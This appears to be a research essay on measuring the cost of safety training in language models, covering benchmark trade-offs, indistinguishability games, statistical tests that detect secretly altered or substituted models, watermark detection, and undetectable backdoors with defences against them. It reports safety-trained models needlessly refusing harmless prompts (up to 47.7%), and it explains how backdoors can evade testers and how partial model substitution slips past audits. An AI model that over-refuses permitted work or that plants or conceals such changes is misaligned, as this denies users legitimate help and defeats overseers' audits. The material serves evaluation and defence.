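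The table gives average scores in percent for one model from each study. Every study used its own tests, so the rows don't show which method is best.

| Method | Model | Safety, before → after | General ability, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal gradient projection | Qwen2.5-7B | 55.8 → 87.8 | 56.9 → 55.0 |
| *SAVeR²* | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.0 → 92.8 | 65.5 → 64.8 |
| Low-conflict heads | Llama-3.1-8B | 67.2 → 92.6 | 66.1 → 61.3 |
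| Alignment pretraining, after assistant training | 6.9 billion parameters | 66 → 91 | 49 → 45 |

#### How close the scores come to parity

Training low-conflict heads lowered Llama's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 87.4% to 77.2%, a drop too large to call parity. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the heads lowered it to 20.8%. In one example, the fully fine-tuned model skipped the working in a question about frogs in two lakes and answered 66 instead of 81.

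The choice of heads explains only part of the improvement. Llama's general average was 36.8 after training all the heads, 57.8 after training a random quarter and 61.3 after training the low-conflict quarter. Training fewer heads therefore accounted for 21 of the 24.5 points gained. When Cai and colleagues combined their selection with a gradient correction, the average reached 64.8, 1.3 points below the original model's, and the safety score was still 89.7.

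Orthogonal gradient projection comes closer to matching the unmodified model on some abilities than on others. With projection, Qwen's safety score on StrongReject rose from 44.8% to 97.1%, while its score for following precise instructions fell from 64.3% to 64.0%. The same training without projection lowered the instruction score to 51.9%. But Qwen's score on the MMLU exam fell from 73.5% to 70.6% with projection, a larger drop than without it. Llama's instruction score fell from 67.3% to 57.7% even with projection.

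The paper's main figure, an "average performance gain" that rises from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen, combines safety with capability. It can therefore rise even if the model loses a skill, as long as safety improves enough. Guanglong Sun and colleagues tell readers to consult the separate scores.

Projection also mainly protects the abilities that the developer chose examples for. In another experiment on Qwen, the model scored 1.9% on a test of short factual questions when the reference examples showed only helpfulness, and 3.2% with examples of truthfulness, close to its original 3.3%.

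Of the four, *SAVeR²* comes closest to matching the unmodified model's general average, and the average rose slightly for a 14-billion-parameter model. On DeepSeek-R1 itself, which has 671 billion parameters, the MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. The 7-billion-parameter model lost six points on a programming test, a difference of ten problems out of 166 that could be noise.

Its needless refusals are a more serious loss. On three sets of harmless prompts that look dangerous, the original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% on average. *SAVeR²* raised this to 47.7%, or to 22.3% with extra training on harmless prompts. The safety scores behind the table match the version without the extra training, so the near-equal general scores probably also come from that version, which refused almost half of those prompts. The general tests use mathematics, programming and exam questions, which rarely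 provoke a refusal.

Tice and colleagues call their safety tax minimal, although scores on two of their seven tests, covering everyday physical reasoning and easy science questions, fell by 11 points each. Adding the documents only near the end of training reduced the average loss from four points to two. Some of either loss may be due to chance, because two training runs of the same kind can produce slightly different models. Each run took about 20,000 hours of H100 graphics processor time, so they couldn't repeat runs to measure this variation.

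#### Evidence of small divergence

In *SAVeR²*, Yichen Sun and colleagues also plot the KL divergence between the original and trained models' output distributions at each token position. It stays high throughout responses to harmful prompts and "very low" on general data. This is better evidence of a narrow change than unchanged scores are. But their training allowed responses of up to 15,360 tokens, and at that length even 0.001 nats per token would total about 15 nats.

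The *SAVeR²* paper also proves a limit on the tax:

tax on reasoning ≤ (L/2) × Σ ηₜ² ‖dₜ‖²

At step t, ηₜ is the step size and dₜ is the combined update direction. L bounds how quickly the gradient can change. The proof bounds how much the average reasoning reward can fall, so it doesn't cover a change in tone or a needless refusal.

A gradient correction that only preserves an average can't guarantee a small divergence. Suppose an update makes half of M's responses to a prompt 10% more likely and the other half 10% less likely. The average log-probability of M's responses falls by only 0.005, and to first order it doesn't change, but the total variation distance is 0.05. An update keeps the distribution fixed to first order only if it is perpendicular to the gradient of every response's log-probability, and a few averaged gradients can't ensure that.

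The other three studies rely on test scores. They may have produced small divergences on ordinary prompts, but the scores can't establish this.

#### Evidence of indistinguishability

None of the four models would pass the full game, because their published safety gains give a tester a large advantage. For example, a single StrongReject prompt gives a tester an advantage of about 0.52 in distinguishing Qwen after orthogonal gradient projection from the unmodified model.

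Some harmless prompts also distinguish the modified model from the original well. The *SAVeR²* model refused 39% of the prompts in FalseReject, a set of harmless requests, even after its extra training, while the original refused 8%. A tester who answers "modified" after a refusal has an advantage of 0.31 from a single prompt. For Llama with retrained low-conflict heads, one school mathematics problem gives an advantage of 0.10. A developer could still pass a game restricted to some other set of prompts, but these four studies don't show that.

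### When the tester has the weights

Reordering a layer's neurons along with their connections changes a model's weights but none of its responses. A tester who compares the modified weights with the originals will notice even a harmless edit like this. A claim that an intervention is costless must therefore be about either the model's behaviour or the kind of model that a training procedure produces.

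*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* defines undetectability by comparing the models that a suspect training procedure produces with those that ordinary training produces. The tester receives a single model and has to say which procedure made it. In the white-box version, the tester gets a complete description of the model and, according to *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), also sees the training data. The 2026 paper adds that this version is strictly harder to pass than the black-box version, because the tester can still run the model on any input.

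Effective safety training therefore fails the white-box game too. The definition is more useful for changes that aren't meant to be visible in the model's behaviour, such as a hidden backdoor.

Comparing training procedures rather than individual models also changes what a developer promises. Two ordinary training runs produce different models, so a user who switches from one model to the other may lose a style of answer they liked. If no efficient tester can tell the procedures apart, their average scores over many runs must be nearly equal, but any particular model may still be worse than the one it replaces.

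The comparison should account for how much models vary between training runs. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the original white-box constructions drew their weights from a known random distribution, which gave the tester a natural baseline. A pretrained language model has one fixed set of weights, and nobody has a formula for the distribution it came from.

Estimating that distribution by repeated training takes a lot of compute. If benchmark averages vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, a developer needs about eight runs of each of two procedures to measure the difference between them to within 1 point at 95% confidence. If each run used as much compute as one of Tice and colleagues' models, the 16 runs would take 320,000 H100 hours, and those models are far smaller than leading commercial ones.

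Researchers have used this kind of comparison for years in machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular training data, such as a patient's records or papers on pathogens. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) frames unlearning as a game between a service provider and its users, in which the provider succeeds if its method produces the same distribution of models as retraining without the data. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) gives a definition that accepts "identical or indistinguishable" distributions.

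Like the conditioned model Mₛ, the retrained model is a fairer reference than M, because the intended loss of dangerous knowledge doesn't count against the method. However, a model that never saw papers on pathogens may also be worse at helping a vaccine researcher, so the researcher may lose something even if the method matches the retrained model perfectly and does no extra damage.

Unlearning methods that use little compute can't reliably match retraining. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) studies methods that use only gradients from the data to be forgotten. The results of these methods depend on the order of the model's earlier training stages, so a method that ignores this order can't match retraining in every case. In the paper's experiments, the loss of accuracy on school mathematics varied by more than 20% between models that went through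 the same stages in different orders.

Some researchers therefore define unlearning by whether the model still reveals the targeted content in tests. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", accepts that retraining a leading model is often infeasible but objects to weakening the definition. It asks developers to name and justify a substitute baseline, or to claim only an easier goal, such as non-disclosure. By that standard, a developer who has shown only that a fine-tuned model keeps its benchmark scores should say so rather than call the fine-tuning costless.

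## Testing whether two models behave the same

A developer who wants stronger evidence than benchmark scores can collect responses from M and M′ and test whether they come from the same distribution. If the test reliably finds a difference, the two systems are distinguishable. If it finds none, they may still differ in a way the test could not detect.

Two rates describe such a test. The false-alarm rate is how often it reports a difference when it compares M with itself. Its power is how often it reports a difference when it compares M with a particular M′. A distinguisher can run the test and answer "modified" whenever it reports a difference, so

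advantage = power − false-alarm rate

A test with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate has an advantage of 0.75. A test with 30% power would miss the same change 70% of the time, so passing it would be weak evidence that the two models behave the same.

No practical test has high power against every possible change. Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about 10^255 different 50-token responses, too many to compare one by one. Testers therefore reduce each response to a few features and miss any change that doesn't affect those features. Only a proof can establish that no efficient tester could detect a difference. An undetectable watermark has such a proof because a tester that could detect it could also be used to break a pseudorandom function. For a passive monitor, the proof is that M's responses reach the user unchanged.

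### How many responses it takes to see a rare change

Suppose M′ needlessly refuses 1 request in 1,000 and M never does. The chance of seeing at least one such refusal in n independent responses is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. To make that chance 95%, a tester needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995 responses

A tester who sees no needless refusals in about 3,000 responses can say with 95% confidence that they occur less than once in 1,000. For other rates, the number of responses needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate. Anthropic's newer filter refuses about 1 harmless query in 2,000, so a tester would need about 6,000 harmless queries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such refusal. In an earlier example, a developer promised an advantage of at most 0.05 over 1,000 prompts, which required at most one changed response in 20,000. To support that promise, the developer would need about 60,000 prompts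 with no changed responses.

Telling the two systems apart is much harder if M sometimes refuses too. A tester needs about 23,500 responses from each system to distinguish a refusal rate of 2 in 1,000 from a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 80% power. All of these figures apply only if the tester's prompts can provoke the behaviour.

### Comparing samples of text

Researchers have developed general tests mainly to catch companies that sell access to one model and secretly serve a cheaper version of it. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It requires only text from both systems:

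MMD = similarity(M, M) + similarity(M′, M′) − 2 × similarity(M, M′)

Each term is the average similarity between two responses to the same prompt. If responses from different systems are less alike than responses from the same system, the total is positive. In the earlier yes-or-no example, let the similarity be 1 when two answers match and 0 otherwise. Two answers from M match 50% of the time, two from M′ match 52% of the time, and an answer from M matches one from M′ 50% of the time. The MMD is therefore 0.50 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.02.

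Chance alone can produce a positive value in a small sample. To allow for this, the tester can shuffle the responses between the two groups many times and recalculate the statistic each time. The tester concludes that the models differ if the original value is larger than, say, 95% of the shuffled ones.

Exact matching is of little use for long responses, because almost no two are identical. Gao and colleagues instead count the positions at which two responses have the same token or character. This makes the test practical, but it can miss some differences between models. Suppose M writes AA or BB with equal probability, and M′ writes AB or BA with equal probability. In both models, each position is A half the time and B half the time, so this version of MMD is zero. Yet a single response is enough to tell the models apart, because they never write the same one.

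Real modifications are usually easier to detect. Gao and colleagues asked five open models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia, with ten responses per passage. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions, which is an advantage of about 0.72. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit versions of the same model.

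More than half the time, the test also detected a change in how Llama 3 8B continued the Wikipedia passages after only 42 small fine-tuning steps on computer code. This is direct evidence that training on one task can change a model's behavior on unrelated ones, although the test doesn't show whether the continuations got worse.

Exact matching works when there are few possible responses. *AgentProv* (2026) applies MMD to an AI agent's choice among a fixed list of tools, where enough samples will reveal any difference in the odds of choosing each tool.

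*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a different approach that requires a local copy of M but only one response per prompt from the service under test.

1. The tester sends a prompt once to the service and 100 times to the local copy.
2. The tester scores each response by how far down M's list of likely next tokens its words were, averaged on a logarithmic scale.
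3. The tester records where the service's response ranks among the 100 local ones.
4. After many prompts, the tester checks whether the ranks are spread evenly.

If the service runs M, its response is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If the service favours more predictable words than M does, its responses will cluster at one end. Like MMD, this test can miss some differences, since two quite different responses can have the same score.

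Zhu and colleagues ran the test with 100 prompts from real chatbot conversations. They averaged its power over the share of requests that a dishonest provider might send to an altered model, from none to all. The average against 4-bit compression was 0.39 for Gemma, 0.59 for Mistral and 0.64 for Llama, compared with 0.21, 0.50 and 0.63 for MMD. The average against 8-bit compression of Gemma and Mistral was 0.05, no better than flagging 5% of services at random. Hidden instructions that encouraged harmful answers were much easier to detect, with averages of at least 0.86.

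Tests can also detect differences that no user would care about. MMD flagged one company's copy of Mistral every time, and Zhu and colleagues traced this to a missing space at the start of each response. Once they restored the space, MMD flagged the copy only 21% of the time. A distinguisher may use a missing space as evidence even though hardly anyone would call it a cost.

### When a model differs from itself

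A strict enough comparison will find differences between a model M and itself. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines ran one prompt through a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. Rounding causes these differences, because adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few parts of the network, other people's requests can also affect which parts process a token.

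But a tester can't dismiss every odd response as rounding, because some come from bugs. Karvonen and colleagues also mention a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks. It blocked the most likely tokens and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

Their own test removes most of the randomness. Serving software commonly adds random noise to every token's score and chooses the token with the highest total. A number called a seed determines the noise. If the provider and the tester agree on a seed, the tester can feed the provider's text through a trusted copy of M and predict each token. Over 98% of tokens match when the provider is honest. When a token doesn't match, the tester measures how far its total fell below the predicted token's, then averages these gaps over many tokens.

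This method is much more sensitive than comparing samples. With 300 tokens, it separated 4-bit compression from honest output almost perfectly. Detecting that the model's intermediate results were stored with fewer digits was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

However, the seed makes this test stricter than the indistinguishability game. The test flags a provider who uses the wrong seed, even though the wrong seed doesn't change the odds of any response. An undetectable watermark would also fail, because it takes its random numbers from a secret key. Failing this test therefore doesn't show that users have lost anything.

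To avoid flagging harmless noise, testers widen the null hypothesis, the assumption of "no difference" that a test tries to reject. They list several acceptable versions of the original model, M, and report a difference only if the tested system matches none of them. When Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial versions of Llama models in summer 2024, they accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, but 11 still failed. On the Wikipedia task, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

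Widening the null hypothesis to count more variation as normal reduces false alarms but makes small changes harder to detect. Karvonen and colleagues pooled results from different processors and configurations to define normal variation. Their standard score then could not reliably detect a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 in one mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, although it could when the tester and the provider used the same set-up.

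Someone also has to decide which versions of a model are acceptable as a baseline. Running the same Qwen model with a widely used software library produced deviations about as large as those from storing intermediate results with fewer digits. Karvonen and colleagues left the library out of their main baseline and say that users should decide whether such differences matter. A developer who claims that a safety measure is costless should publish which versions the baseline includes, since a broad enough baseline would hide almost any change in behavior.

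### When only some requests reach the altered model

A provider can make a change harder to detect by applying it to only some requests. If a randomly chosen share r of requests goes to an altered model, the total variation distance from M is r times what it would be if all requests went there. MMD is multiplied by r² instead, because it measures a squared difference. If a tenth of requests are affected, MMD falls to a hundredth of its full value, and the tester needs roughly 100 times as many responses. A tester who can recognise individual altered responses needs only about ten times as many.

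Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, therefore look for individual responses that M would be unlikely to write. The tester runs each response through a local copy of M and calculates

z = (surprisal of the response − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

Honest providers differ in temperature and other settings, which shifts the scores of all responses together. To cancel this shift, the tester finds the temperature at which the scores average to about zero, then counts the responses with z above 3. To set a threshold for this count, the tester runs M locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, finds for each one a count that honest batches exceed at most 5% of the time, and uses the highest of these counts.

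The choice of configurations affects the false alarm rate. Some providers penalise repeated words, and when the list left out such settings, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27% of audits that used short responses. With those settings included, the rate was 3.5%, and false alarms never exceeded 6.9% for any of the 26 ordinary services in the study.

The table gives the test's power for some of the combinations that Mei and colleagues tried. The first three power columns are for 200 requests and the last is for 400. Short responses have at most 30 tokens and long ones at most 400.

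| Advertised model | Model that secretly answers some requests | 5% of requests | 10% | 25% | 10%, with 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short responses | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B, short responses | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.29 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, short responses | Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
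| Qwen3.8-27B, long responses | Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long responses | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

A substitute from another company is easy to detect, but the previous release of the same model can be very hard to detect. When the developer's own platform served Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release could have answered a quarter of all long requests and the test would have missed it 93% of the time. With 200 requests for short responses and the same list of legitimate configurations, adapted versions of MMD and the rank test never detected the main substitute when it answered 10% of requests. With a single accepted configuration, those tests would probably have detected it more often, but they would also have raised more false alarms.

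A safety filter that redirects some requests to an older model creates the same kind of mixture. Claude Fable 5's filter does this in fewer than 5% of sessions, but it chooses requests by topic, so a tester who asks only about virology would see far more redirected requests than one who samples ordinary traffic. Instructions added by the provider are also easy to detect. One service in the study openly adds its own, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short responses and 99% of audits with long responses.

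### Testing for a watermark without the original model

Some tests don't need M at all, because the modification leaves a recognisable pattern. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, built tests of this kind for three families of watermarks. For Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme, which reuses a fixed cycle of key values, the tester sends the prompt "This is the story of" 1,000 times and counts the different 50-token responses. An unmarked model should give about 1,000 different ones. If the cycle has k starting points, the expected number is

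k × (1 − (1 − 1/k)^1000)

This is about 251 for k = 256 and about 791 for k = 2,048. Even with the longer cycle, the typical result on three open models would have had a probability below one in 500,000 if the model had no watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues estimate that this test costs less than $0.30.

They also ran their tests on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro and found no significant evidence of a watermark. They draw no conclusion about whether those services used watermarks, because the tests have no guaranteed power and could miss a scheme based on a different idea. They name Christ and colleagues' undetectable scheme as an example, though they don't consider it practical yet.

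### Changes that nobody can find

A dishonest developer can also use this definition. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can sometimes hide a backdoor that no efficient tester can find.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical tax authority that buys a model to flag suspicious returns. The model is 90% accurate on ordinary returns, but the seller knows how to get any return approved by making a small change to it, such as a different abbreviation in the address, and can charge tax evaders for doing so. If the backdoor is undetectable, the model passes the indistinguishability game against an honestly trained one. It is unsafe, and the seller planted the flaw deliberately, but its ordinary users lose nothing they could measure.

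### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether one exists. Goldwasser and colleagues compare this to handwashing, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

Suppose the correct output is close to a linear function of the input, like a price that rises steadily with size and age. To get a trustworthy prediction for an input x, the defender randomly picks two other points on a straight line through x and runs the suspect model on them. The defender uses the line through those two outputs to predict the output at x, repeats this with new points and takes the median of the predictions. This avoids relying on the model's own output at x, which the attacker may have corrupted. Each of the other points, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input, so the model's output there is usually accurate.

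The method amplifies small errors. The basic version guarantees predictions accurate to within δ only if the suspect model is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs, where n is the number of input variables. With ten variables, guaranteeing a prediction to within 1 unit requires the model's answers to usually be within 0.005. But the defender needs no new training data, and the number of questions doesn't grow with n.

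The defence has two main conditions. The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest random sample of correctly labelled examples. The correct answers must also have a suitable known structure, which the defender generally has to assume. Goldwasser and colleagues give methods for functions close to linear ones, for polynomials and for a class that includes shallow decision trees. These results also require ordinary inputs to be spread uniformly over a known set.

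No method of this kind can beat retraining on every task. If the correct answers have no pattern, asking the model about one input gives no information about another, so the defender might as well collect labelled examples and train a new model. Essays and conversations have no known structure of the required kind. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence for future defences of real systems.

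A successful defence doesn't preserve the suspect model, either. In its strongest form, it produces nearly the same distribution of clean models whichever accurate model the attacker supplied. As with the conditioned model Mₛ, the result is compared with a safe system rather than the unmodified one. For yes-or-no labels, one of the guarantees allows the clean model an error rate slightly more than four times the maximum assumed for the suspect model. If the suspect model's error rate was at most 0.1%, the clean model's could be just over 0.4%, so even a proven removal may reduce accuracy.

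### Telling users about changes they can't detect

A developer can announce an undetectable change without weakening the indistinguishability guarantee, because the definition already covers testers who know everything about the method except the key. If a company told its customers that its text carries an undetectable watermark, the customers still couldn't tell a marked response from an unmarked one.

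Disclosure, unlike indistinguishability, lets users object for reasons unrelated to the text, such as data retention. But a formal notice may achieve little if few people read it, as with Anthropic's notice of Fable 5's covert limits.

Few companies volunteer this information. Of the nine companies in Gao and colleagues' audit, only two had disclosed optimisations that change a model's output distribution. One of them, Together.ai, had disclosed quantization and passed every test, so a customer who relied on the tests alone would not have learned about it. (Liang co-founded Together.ai, but the paper says the company knew nothing of the audit before publication.)

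Users can't verify an announcement about an undetectable change, so a dishonest developer could announce a watermark while hiding a backdoor. Cryptographic proofs could show that the declared model produced a given response, but they take far too long to generate. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about half an hour per token for a 13-billion-parameter model, or roughly 41 days for a 2,000-token response. The proof also wouldn't show that the declared model has no backdoor. For now, an outside auditor with access to the training process, the serving software and the keys is a more realistic check.
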